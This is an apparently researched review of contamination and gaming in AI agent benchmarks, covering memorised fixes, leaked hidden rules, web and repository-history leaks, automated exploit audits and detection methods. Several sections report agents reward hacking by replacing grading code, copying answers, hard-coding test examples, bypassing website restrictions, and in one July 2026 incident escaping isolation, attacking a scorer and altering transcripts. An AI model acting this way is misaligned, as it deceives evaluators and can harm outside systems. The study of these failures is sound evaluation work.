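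These faults had been hard to find earlier because weaker agents rarely got far enough to encounter them. Many couldn't install the software a paper's code needed. In one case, the benchmark's makers had run the code three times and got the same answer each time. After several good agents failed the task, the researchers ran the code again and discovered that the answer could vary.

Nadgir and colleagues corrected or removed the affected tasks and added ten new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%, so the faults had not created the saturation. Agents could do this kind of work, and the second assumption holds for the repaired benchmark, though not for SWE-bench Verified.

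Nadgir and colleagues also built a set of 19 tasks, most of them from fields that CORE-Bench had not covered, such as physics and engineering. Two agents scored 100%, and the fifth-best scored 89.5%. They call this set saturated too, but with so few tasks, their method would treat even a 28-point gap as a tie. The high scores are better evidence than the tie that the skill carries over to other fields.

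Agents with equal accuracy still differed in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting both scored 97.4% on the 39 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Dong, Zhan and Hu found a similar spread among tied agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from $0.44 to $2.47 per run. They caution that when agents share a scaffold, such differences mostly reflect the model's price and how much text it produces. Cost can help a buyer choose between tied agents, but it is a poor measure of ability.

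The scaffold affected results more than one would guess from the leading scores. GPT-5.4 at a medium reasoning setting scored 94.9% in one scaffold and 51.3% in another. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in two scaffolds, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

To measure reliability, Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times on each task. The more accurate agents were also more consistent. The agents succeeded 93% of the time, but when asked how confident they were, they answered 32% on average. Their stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so a user would still have to check every result, even from an agent with an almost perfect score.

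Finally, the researchers tested whether an agent helps people reproduce published results. Five evaluators worked on 20 papers in 50 sessions, half of them with an agent. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long on average. Five of those 25 sessions hit the three-hour limit, while none of the sessions with an agent did, so the real difference is probably larger. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work after the initial setup.

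The evaluators co-wrote the study and knew when they were using an agent, which may have affected how they worked. They also had no independently verified results to check their answers against, so some of the faster sessions may have ended in a wrong answer.

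## What training on a task's solution is worth to an agent

A model that remembers the human repair can pass a test that is unfair to other models. An agent can benefit from remembering much less than a whole solution. This counts against the third assumption, under which remembering a solution should help an agent little because it can't simply replay the solution in an environment that responds. How much a memory helps depends on which part of the task it covers and on how much the environment changes between runs.

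### How tasks get into the training data

A software task's solution can most easily enter training data through the project's own repository. Any recent copy of sympy should contain the fix for kernS, so a company can train on the answer without collecting the benchmark. The projects' release notes are also public and, OpenAI points out, widely discussed.

Publishing a benchmark creates more copies of its contents. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the tasks, reference patches, tests and leaderboard results can end up in a model's training text or in the smaller datasets developers use for fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).

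A published trajectory reveals more than a patch because it shows which files the agent opened, which commands it ran and which ideas failed. Developers also train smaller models on trajectories from stronger ones. If the stronger model has memorized a benchmark, its trajectories may transfer some of the memorized content to a model whose developers never used the benchmark.

Developers build practice environments that resemble a benchmark and train agents in them. The agents learn by imitating successful runs or through reinforcement learning, which rewards runs that succeed. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as contamination, because the environments need not contain any of the benchmark's tasks.

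*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes two measures to keep models from training on the repositories behind its tasks. The public tasks come only from projects under strong copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. This was meant to discourage companies from training on the code. Another set of tasks comes from private code acquired from startups. These measures may have helped, since OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorisation on the public tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model it probed reproduced a complete gold patch. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since both reported some memorisation on SWE-bench Pro.

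### What an agent can still use when the environment changes

The table shows when different kinds of memory remain useful.

| What the model remembers | Repository that is identical in every run | Website or game that varies |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer, such as a patch or a price | Works as it is | Works only if the answer doesn't depend on what changed |
| The place to edit or click | Works | Works until that part of the site or map moves |
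| A hidden requirement | Works until the tests change | Works until the tests change |
| A plan | Works | Usually works, but the agent has to fill in new details |
| The layout of the environment | Works | Works if only the contents change |

A model could complete an interactive task by replaying a memorised trajectory if the environment always starts in the same state and follows fixed rules, because the same actions then produce the same responses. If each step of a 50-step trajectory instead has a 5% chance of a change that makes the memorised action wrong, blind replay succeeds only 8% of the time. With a 1% chance per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. More steps therefore protect a benchmark against replay only if the environment varies. An agent that can adapt will do better than these figures because it can use the memorised trajectory as a plan.

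### A repository that never changes

Every agent that attempts the kernS task starts with the same copy of sympy. A model that remembers the repair still has to open the file and make the edit, as the third assumption says, but it can skip searching the code and diagnosing the bug. A responsive environment can also make a partial memory more useful, because the model can check what it remembers against the code. If it recalls the right function but gets a line wrong, the error message may help it correct the mistake.

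Ord's constant-hazard formula gives a rough estimate of the agent's gain. If memory of the solution halves the work, the new success rate is the square root of the old one. The relative gain is largest on the tasks that are hardest for the agent. A success rate of 81% on an easy task rises to 90%, while a rate of 25% on a harder task doubles to 50%.

*BenchChecker* (2026) found this pattern when it recalculated leaderboard scores without the cases it identified as contaminated. Each of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified lost more than 20% of its score on tasks that should take an engineer one to four hours, but less than 10% on shorter tasks. The largest overall loss was 11.8%, which would reduce a score of 75% to about 66%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark covering several programming languages, losses averaged about 20% on easy tasks and 40% on medium ones, and one entry lost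 55.9% overall. Scaffolds that used the same model lost similar amounts there, so the effect seems to come from the model.

These losses overstate the value of memory if the agents could have solved some of the excluded tasks anyway. The figure for long tasks also depends on few cases. SWE-bench Verified has only 45 tasks that take more than an hour, so an agent that had solved half of them would lose 20% of its score on them if four or five successes were removed. Still, the evidence does not support the idea that longer software tasks are safer from contamination.

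### The "edit_only" parameter

Sometimes an agent needs to remember only one word of the solution. In django-14725, a task from the web framework Django, the agent must add a way to stop a type of web form from creating new records. The hidden tests require a parameter named "edit_only", but the task description doesn't specify that name. As with get_annotation in the pylint task, an agent that chooses a different name fails.

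GPT-5.2 used the correct parameter name, "edit_only". According to OpenAI, the model's written reasoning showed knowledge of the release notes. The model wrote that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, and that it might not exist yet because the code it was given was a development version of 4.1. It then decided to add the parameter, noting that "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

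Suppose an agent would guess the required name only once in 50 attempts but does the rest of the task correctly 80% of the time. It passes 1.6% of the time without having memorized the name, and 80% of the time if it has. Memorizing the name makes the agent 50 times as likely to pass whether the rest of the work takes ten steps or a thousand, so making a task longer does not reduce the relative advantage of knowing a hidden requirement.

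The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified, slightly more than the best score's six-point rise over the previous six months. How many of the solutions depended on memory is unclear, because OpenAI quotes the model's reasoning only for the "edit_only" task. Some of the others may have been good guesses.

The "edit_only" task was meant to measure whether an agent can build a feature from a description, but a model that can do this would probably still fail if it had not been trained on Django's release notes. Knowing the parameter can also be seen as innocent, since a human developer who follows Django's releases would know it too, and such knowledge is useful at work.

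### Hidden rules in Terminal-Bench

The tasks in Terminal-Bench are not taken from a project's history in this way, so release notes can't explain how a model knows their hidden rules. Schaeffer and Räuker nevertheless found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with one attempt per task and an automatic judge. While solving 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated a possible hidden rule on nine and K3 on one. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions for 66 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated one on 34 and K3 on six. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges, yet K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges used in the hidden tests. Vocal ranges are textbook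 knowledge, so this example proves little by itself, but textbook knowledge is unlikely to explain such a large difference between two closely related models.

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, the stage after initial training on large amounts of text. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that, according to Moonshot, the extra training included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The hidden rules therefore probably entered the model during post-training. Timing may also have played a part, since most of the tasks came out in July, the same month as K3, and K3's developers had little opportunity to train on them.

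In a task on measuring radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction but rejected it, despite a concern about the physics, because it believed its instructions ruled the correction out. The task contains no such instruction. The model's answer fell within the range the hidden test accepts.

Remembering a task's rule still helps an agent if an evaluator moves files or changes the data, because the grader applies the same rule. But when Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a remembered rule that had helped K3.1 Pro pass, the model kept following the old rule instead of the new instructions.

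The effect on the model's overall score is uncertain. Qin and colleagues saw a possible rule during normal work on nine tasks. Even if K3.1 Pro would otherwise have failed all nine, that would account for at most 14 points. The effect could be larger if the model also used memories it didn't state, or smaller if it could have solved some of the nine without help.

### A website that changes

A model trained on the solution to a live-website task can often reuse the procedure after the answer has gone out of date. Suppose a task asks for the cheapest hotel room on two given dates. The price the model saw in training will probably be wrong by the time of the test, but the model can still use what it learned about where the site keeps its filters, how to enter the dates and whether the first price shown includes tax. Similarly, if a game shuffles its map, a remembered route becomes useless,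 but the rules and a general strategy still work.

In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) measured how this kind of familiarity affects performance. They built working copies of four websites covered by WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live sites, and filled the copies with realistic invented data. They then fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on successful trajectories collected there. The control model was trained on a small amount of data from unrelated sites. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed on the real sites, along with the result for the team's full model, Fara1.5-9B, which had much more varied training.

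| Site | Unrelated practice only | With practice on the copies | Fara1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5 | 92.5 | 96.7 |
| Apple | 68.8 | 81.3 | 85.4 |
| Hugging Face | 59.5 | 73.0 | 87.4 |
| GitHub | 75.6 | 85.4 | 88.6 |
| All four | 73.4 | 83.4 | 89.8 |

Practice on the copies cut failures by more than a third, even though the real sites had different content and advertisements and somewhat different layouts. Some of the ten-point gain may come from the additional training itself, because the control model did not get an equal amount of extra practice elsewhere. Fara1.5-9B did better still, so broad practice can help more than practice on copies of the test sites.

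Training had a larger effect when the environment stayed the same and only the tasks were new. In six synthetic applications, including an email program and a calendar, Fara1.5-9B completed 71.8% of new tasks, while the team's previous model, which had not been trained in those applications, completed 18.8%. The newer model is also better in general, but it led by only 13 points on the full WebVoyager benchmark. GPT-5.4, which had produced the training trajectories, completed 79.4% of the tasks in the synthetic applications.

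Training on the answers to question sets has had effects of a similar size. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary examples mixed with three copies of six whole benchmarks. Its average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a model trained on a similar number of ordinary examples. Training on 1.2 million ordinary examples raised the score more than the leaked answers did, to 61.2%.

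Leaks can matter more when models learn the answers thoroughly. Qin and colleagues found that one base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, could write out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and their reference solutions. When they marked every leaked item as wrong across 20 benchmarks, the model's average score fell by 16.6 points, and it dropped from first to last among four models. The 16.6 points are an upper limit on how much the detected leaks raised its average, because the model could presumably have solved some of those items without having seen them.

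### How well practice transfers

If practice in look-alike environments teaches a general skill, agents should also improve in other environments. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, generated 1,535 practice tasks with the same components as Terminal-Bench tasks: an instruction, a working environment, a reference solution, hidden tests and run settings. They removed overlaps with the benchmarks and fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on 2,852 trajectories from a stronger model.

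The model improved on all 12 benchmarks in the study. It gained 14.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 13.9 on version 2.1, compared with 11.7 on the business workflows of AutomationBench and 11.3 on VitaBench. Since the Terminal-Bench gains were only slightly larger, most of what the model learned was probably not specific to Terminal-Bench. However, the difference is not a precise measure of benchmark-specific learning, because some benchmarks leave more room for improvement than others.

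Practice in a single environment transfers less well. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning in one environment and tested them in others. Most improved in the new environments, but much less than in the training environment, and some got worse. For example, training 7-billion-parameter models on BabyAI, in which an agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms, lowered their average score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 28.6 to 10.3. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), which used WebShop and three other environments, also found large gains in the training environments and frequent losses elsewhere.

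Training seems to help less when the test environment differs more from the training environment. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), skills carried over from one web environment to another, but performance dropped sharply when agents trained on the web had to do household tasks in a text-based world. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compared agents trained on synthetic websites that had passed checks with agents trained on unchecked ones. The checks improved success by 16.5 points on MiniWoB++ and 14.2 on WebShop, which resemble the training sites in structure, but by only 6.2 on tasks compatible with WebArena, which resembles them less.

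*CrossEnv* (2026) is a partial exception. Its agents improved on average even on the test tasks least similar to their training, and gains did not consistently increase with similarity. Although the training workflows had at most 14 tool calls, the two larger models also improved on workflows of 24 to 28 calls, while the smallest declined late in training. The training tasks combined several environments, which may have kept the agents from relying on the details of any one.

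### Contamination or legitimate practice

Qin and colleagues distinguish "benchleaking", in which the test items enter training, from "benchmaxxing", in which developers train on similar examples, tune a model to the answer format or guess what the grader rewards. Few people defend benchleaking, but there is disagreement about how much of what others call benchmaxxing is ordinary teaching.

Critics point to scores that fall when a task changes slightly. Lo and Lo's MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, and updates the tests to match. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%, so Kimi's failure rate nearly doubled. They consider this a sign of overfitting. DeepSWE's tasks are original, according to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), so the models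 probably weren't recalling old repairs from public repositories. But the altered tasks may also be harder. Evaluators could check by testing a model whose training ended before DeepSWE came out, since any drop in its scores could not come from familiarity with the originals.

Habits learned from practice on graded tasks may also show up in unrelated work. The biotechnology company LatchBio read trajectories from 2,544 runs of Kimi K3 on its biology benchmarks. It reports in *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* that the model kept referring to a "grader", even when there was none, and spent much of its effort trying to infer what the test's author wanted. K3's scores on coding benchmarks rivalled those of the best models of the time, but on most of LatchBio's tests it performed more like the older Claude Opus 4.6. These results would fit heavy practice on graded tasks, though a model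 can also be better at coding than at biology for other reasons.

Defenders reply that agents acquire skills through practice. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) argues that varied, realistic tasks with detailed grading teach skills that transfer, and attributes its agents' gains on other tests to these features. Zou and colleagues' results support this view more strongly because they cover 12 benchmarks. It makes little sense to call a gain contamination if it extends to work that looks nothing like the benchmark. But a higher score is of little use to anyone whose work differs from the test if the gain disappears after a change as small as requiring lowercase filenames.

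Even legitimate practice can make comparisons between models misleading. The ten-point gain from practice on copied websites is a real improvement for someone who wants an agent to use those four sites. But a model without that practice would score lower on the benchmark, even though it might be just as good on every other site.

Defenders also argue that reading a program's code is not the same as being able to reproduce it. *ProgramBench Vetted*, from Vetto, a company that builds agent tasks, applies this argument to ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a compiled program that it can run but not read and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The originals are open source and include SQLite, a widely used database, so models may well have seen their code. Vetto compares the problem to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on a fact in one direction often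 can't state it in the other, but this is only an analogy. ProgramBench does have one clear advantage over the Django task. An agent can discover much of the required behaviour by running the original program, and four leading agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions doing so. Remembering those details from training therefore helps less.

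## Answers and scores within the agent's reach during the test

An agent can also find a task's solution during the test, without having trained on it. Its tools for acting on its environment can therefore break the fourth assumption, that nothing within its reach gives away the answer or the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that the abilities that make agents useful also make them harder to evaluate.

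If an agent finds the answer and submits it, the grader correctly accepts it, but the score no longer reflects the skill the test was meant to measure. An agent that can alter the grading doesn't need an answer. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats these as separate problems because they need different remedies. Hiding the answer doesn't stop an agent from editing the grader, and even a well-protected grader will accept a copied answer.

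### Answers on the web

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They logged every page the agents retrieved and checked those pages for copies of the benchmarks hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. In one run, the agent compared its own answer with the one in a user-uploaded copy and submitted the copy's answer instead.

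*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar study on six sets of medical questions, mostly with the agent Tongyi Deep Research. The study used a language model to judge whether a retrieved page revealed the answer. The table shows how often each study found a leak.

| Questions | Agent | Share of attempts with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Three Perplexity agents | 3.4% |
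| GPQA | Three Perplexity agents | 1.9–4.2% |
| SimpleQA | Three Perplexity agents | 1.0–1.2% |
| MedMCQA | Tongyi | 24% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | Tongyi | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | Tongyi | 3.0% |
| MedQA | Tongyi | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 medical questions | Tongyi | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | Tongyi | 0.9% |
| MedQA, sample of 100 questions | Gemini Deep Research | 60% |

Older exam questions leak more because many revision sites and forums have copied them. Leakage also depends on the agent. On MedQA, Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and its answer about 20 times as often as Tongyi. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read the site's previews. A benchmark's makers therefore can't certify in advance that it is free of such leaks,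 and Angulo and colleagues argue that evaluators should report on them for every run.

Han and colleagues measured the effect on scores by blocking Hugging Face and repeating the leaked questions. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. They make up about 3% of all questions, so the effect on the whole score is at most about half a point. Repeating the leaked questions was a better test than comparing them with the rest. On GPQA, the agents did no better on leaked questions than on others, but one agent did worse on the leaked questions with the site blocked.

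Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, but this estimate is weaker. It matches the gap between Tongyi's score on all 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (24.8%) and its score on the questions where its search results included no dataset or exam site (20.8%). The gap measures inflation only if both groups of questions are equally hard. On MedMCQA, where almost a quarter of the answers leaked, the same comparison gives the opposite result, with 87.3% on all questions and 90.2% on the unaffected ones. Agents probably search longer when a question is hard, and so come across more of these sites. Tongyi also found the actual answer to only three of the 149 Humanity's Last Exam questions, which could add at most two points to its score.

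In web research, longer tasks give an agent more chances to find a leaked answer. On MedMCQA, Tongyi took about 16 turns per question, and 2.3% of its turns returned a leaked answer. If every turn carried the same independent risk, the agent would find answers to 31% of the questions, compared with the 24% it did find. Under the same assumption, it would find an answer in 69% of tasks with 50 turns. The true figure would be lower because some answers are not online.

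### Corrected scores on BrowseComp

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require extensive browsing, so evaluators can't turn off web access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally gave a score of 86.81% for a system in which one agent hands out research to several others. In March, Anthropic ran an improved check for cheating, which flagged 11 answers (0.9% of the questions) that the system had reached by an unintended route. Anthropic blocked the pages that leaked answers and ran the 11 questions again. The system still answered eight correctly, so its score fell only to 86.57%.

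For a single agent, the improved check found three cases that the original check had missed. Anthropic marked all three as wrong without a second attempt, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Both corrections came to about a quarter of a point, but only because Anthropic gave the larger system a second attempt at its 11 flagged questions. Marking all 11 answers as wrong would have lowered that system's score to 85.94%, which the repeat runs suggest would have been too harsh.

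A system with several agents runs more searches, so it should encounter more leaks. The counts of 11 and three can't confirm this, because the count of three excludes anything the original check had already caught.

These corrections are small compared with the 3.7-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 on BrowseComp. But *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises the possibility that, even without a leak, a score can overstate an agent's search skill if the agent already knows the answer and searches only to confirm it.

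### Repairs in the repository's history

An agent working on a software task may find the solution without going online. In 2025, SWE-bench's maintainers documented a loophole in agent evaluations that arose because the benchmark's copies of projects still contained later version history.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, IQuest-Coder-V1, that copied answers from the project history. Its developers had reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%. Its real ability probably lies between the two scores, since it might have solved some of the tasks unaided. Angulo and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues, in which agents scored lower when they could not see later changes to the project.

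This leak could raise a score by far more than the web leaks did on BrowseComp, because one oversight exposed the solutions to a whole benchmark. It is also easier to repair, because evaluators can delete the later history, which a programmer fixing a new bug wouldn't have.

### The Berkeley audits

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Hao Wang, audited eight popular agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's program scored 100% or close to it on six of them without solving any tasks. It scored 73% on OSWorld and about 98% on GAIA, whose makers had argued that higher accuracy reflects real progress.

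A month later, Wang, Li and colleagues published BenchJack, a system that automates such audits. Its coding agent first studies how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, then checks the design against a list of eight kinds of flaw. It then writes a program that collects as many points as possible without doing the tasks. The program must run through the benchmark's official entry point and may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

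BenchJack found a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks it audited. The exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, but not on AgentBench, which mixes very different kinds of task. In April, the exploit score on OSWorld had been only 73%, so a benchmark that withstands an audit may still fail a later one.

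The table shows how many of the ten benchmarks had each flaw as a main route to the score. Four benchmarks had two.

| Flaw | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| The grader trusts results that the agent can influence | 4 |
| The agent can reach the reference answers | 2 |
| The grader runs the agent's input as code | 2 |
| The grader accepts loosely matching text | 1 |
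| The scoring rules have gaps | 1 |
| The agent can plant instructions for an AI judge | 0 |
| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | 0 |

In most of these benchmarks, the main flaws let an agent tamper with its score rather than see the answers. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the tests run in an environment the agent can alter, and the grader accepts whatever result they produce. BenchJack reported 219 flaws. Most affect either one task or the entire benchmark, so the total is a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is. One flaw that affects the entire benchmark can raise an agent's score more than dozens that each affect a single task.

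Wang, Li and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones in the repaired versions. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. The researchers conclude that small repairs can't secure a benchmark when the agent and the grader share an environment, and that its makers have to redesign it.

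The other four, AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, separated the agent from the grader better from the start. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of their tasks, and none in WebArena and OSWorld. Those two may still have exploits that BenchJack failed to find.

### How often agents cheat in ordinary runs

BenchJack looks for exploits and can read the benchmark's source code, whereas an ordinary agent is given a task to complete, usually without seeing how the grader works. The audits therefore show that most of these benchmarks would give high scores to an agent that set out to cheat, but not that existing scores come from cheating.

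The highest measured rates of reward hacking come from METR's tests in 2025. Wang, Li and colleagues cite METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in more than 30% of evaluation runs, for instance by replacing parts of the grading program while it ran. The rate depended heavily on the task, and Buntz reports that it reached 100% on some tasks in RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, where the model can see the scoring function.

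The other measured rates are hard to compare with METR's because every rate depends on how easily the agent could find a shortcut and how thoroughly the evaluators looked for it. IQuest-Coder-V1 copied about a quarter of its correct answers, while Anthropic flagged unintended solutions on 0.9% of BrowseComp questions. Undetected cases would make the true rates higher. Newer models may also behave differently from o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

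The rate of cheating can also overstate the error in a score. If an agent cheats in 30% of its runs but would have solved half of those tasks honestly, cheating adds at most 15 percentage points to its score. Marking all the cheating runs as failures may then understate what the agent can do.

In the most extreme known case, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability, as Angulo and colleagues recount. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key. An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that the attack was aimed at the scorer. The incident shows that a capable agent can defeat the isolation evaluators rely on. However, OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards for the test, and a single incident can't establish how common such behaviour is.

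### Scores of 90 that fell to 9.9

Even without cheating, an agent that can see part of its score during the test may improve that part without doing the whole job. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking coding agents to build or improve other agents. In 20 of the 25 tasks, the builder receives a written requirement and two example cases. It can submit its work repeatedly and see its score on the examples. The evaluators then freeze the finished agent and run it on six cases that the builder has never seen.

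In 11 runs where the builder had to create an agent from scratch, it finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples, but the agents it delivered averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

Part of this gap comes from fitting the product to the examples. One of the 11 builders wrote its two examples into the program. But the unseen cases are also harder by design, because they cover requirements the examples leave out. Many of the new agents also barely worked. Across all creation tasks, 58% of the traced runs on unseen cases failed a basic validity check, mostly because the program crashed or ran out of time. When the researchers had all ten agents built again with more time per case, the agents averaged 70.3 on the visible examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases.

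The five remaining tasks allow a fairer comparison because the visible and unseen cases come from the same pool. The builder improves an existing agent in these tasks, and its changes raised scores by an average of 13.1 points on visible cases but only 1.8 on unseen ones. Some of the difference is luck, since the evaluators keep whichever version did best on the visible cases. But luck can hardly explain the largest gap, on PinchBench, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones. That version used keywords to sort tasks into the categories DeepSeek-V4-Pro had seen, with prepared instructions for each.

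Hiding every example would make the test worse. When builders had no examples for two of the tasks, the agents they delivered averaged 0 and 4.2 points. With two examples, the averages rose to 34.3 and 33.5, and four examples brought no further gain. A builder needs some examples to work out what the customer wants, so evaluators have to hold back other cases to check its understanding.

### What the remedies cost in realism

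Evaluators can protect the grader with almost no loss of realism by copying the agent's finished work into a clean environment and running the tests there, as a company might test a programmer's code on a separate machine. Wang, Qian and colleagues do this in AgentSWE, and they keep the unseen cases, scoring rules and passwords out of the builder's workspace. However, they have published the unseen cases on GitHub, so a future builder with web access could look them up.

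Answers on the web are harder to remove. A blocklist stops the agent from opening certain pages and leaves the rest of the web available, but it covers only the leaks that evaluators know about. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes a test in which agents build their own solutions to large sets of questions. The test's blocklist has to cover both the answers and models trained on them. Because the list might be incomplete, the researchers also had an AI judge review all 60 runs.

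Han and colleagues found that blocking Hugging Face lowered overall scores only modestly. They also found that limiting the search to pages published before the benchmark lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. This suggests that later pages on other sites also contain answers, though some of the loss may come from removing newer pages with legitimate evidence. Blocking more sites makes the test less realistic, since programmers and researchers routinely use sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face.

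Evaluators can avoid the live web by giving the agent a fixed collection of saved pages. They can search the collection for leaked answers before the test, and every agent works with the same material. But the agent no longer has to cope with changing pages, and a small collection may be much easier to search than the billions of pages online, so a score on saved pages isn't a good estimate of how well an agent would do on the live web.

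Cutting off the internet completely works best for tasks that need little outside information. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic did this for its internal evaluations in October 2026, after Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. Isolation also protects outsiders from the agent. It limits tests of web research more than tests of bug repair, because evaluators can't test web research realistically offline. Programmers usually need documentation and software packages too, but evaluators can supply local copies.

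Reviewing transcripts after the run doesn't restrict the agent. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic combines this review with a blocklist. Another Claude model reads every transcript, people check the ones it flags, and Anthropic marks the answers in confirmed cases as wrong. An improved version of the check later found three more cases, which lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. But a transcript is poor evidence if the agent has escaped its environment, and investigators of the July incident found altered transcripts.

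Evaluators could also tell the agent not to look for the answers. Angulo and colleagues don't count this as a control, because it works only if the agent obeys.

To compare published scores, readers need to know which of these measures the evaluators took, but few reports include this information. Two coders working for Angulo and colleagues examined system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Of these documents, 21 covered tests in which the model could have obtained outside information. Only one of the 21 clearly described a control against leaks, and seven others mentioned one without enough detail. The coders often disagreed on this item, so the numbers are rough.

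## How contamination is detected and what each check can show

The fifth assumption is that evaluators can tell when a leak has raised a score. Run-time leaks often leave a trace, because the agent has to open the page or file that holds the answer. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer training contamination from a model's behaviour. Even if they find that a model has seen a task, they still don't know how much this raised its score. If they find no contamination, the check may have been too weak to detect it.

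### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the benchmark's text, but outsiders can do this only for the few models whose data is public. Zhou and colleagues searched the training data of StarCoder, an open coding model, and found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified there after experts had checked the automatic matches (cited in Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025, *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*).

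Developers can search their own training data for overlap with benchmarks. Before training, Zou and colleagues compared the descriptions of their 1,535 practice tasks with 3,251 items from 12 benchmarks and found no sequence of 13 or more words that appeared in both. That test would miss a paraphrase, so they also ranked pairs by shared vocabulary, shared five-word phrases, and short shared sequences of words and mathematical symbols. They then used a language model to compare the full text of the 190 closest pairs, and it classified none as copies or close paraphrases.

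This search supports only the claim that the practice tasks don't repeat the benchmarks' tasks. It left out the benchmarks' reference answers and the trajectories used for training, so it could not find a benchmark's solution in those trajectories. It also didn't cover the data used to train the base model or the stronger model that produced the trajectories. About two-thirds of the 3,251 items were mathematics or cipher questions, not agent tasks.

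For a closed model, outsiders can at least check whether the benchmark's material was available to train on. The *AgentSeal* audit looks for SWE-bench Pro's tasks, gold patches and test material in public code and in indexes that resemble training data. Finding this material in public doesn't prove that any model memorised it.

Searches for copied text work least well when the useful information appears in another form. For example, Django's release notes can reveal the parameter name "edit_only" without resembling the benchmark task.

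### Canary strings and likelihood tests

A canary string is a unique marker that a benchmark's makers put in its files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly by these markers and that benchmark makers put passwords on published files. If a model can complete the marker, it was almost certainly trained on text that contained it, though not necessarily on any particular task.

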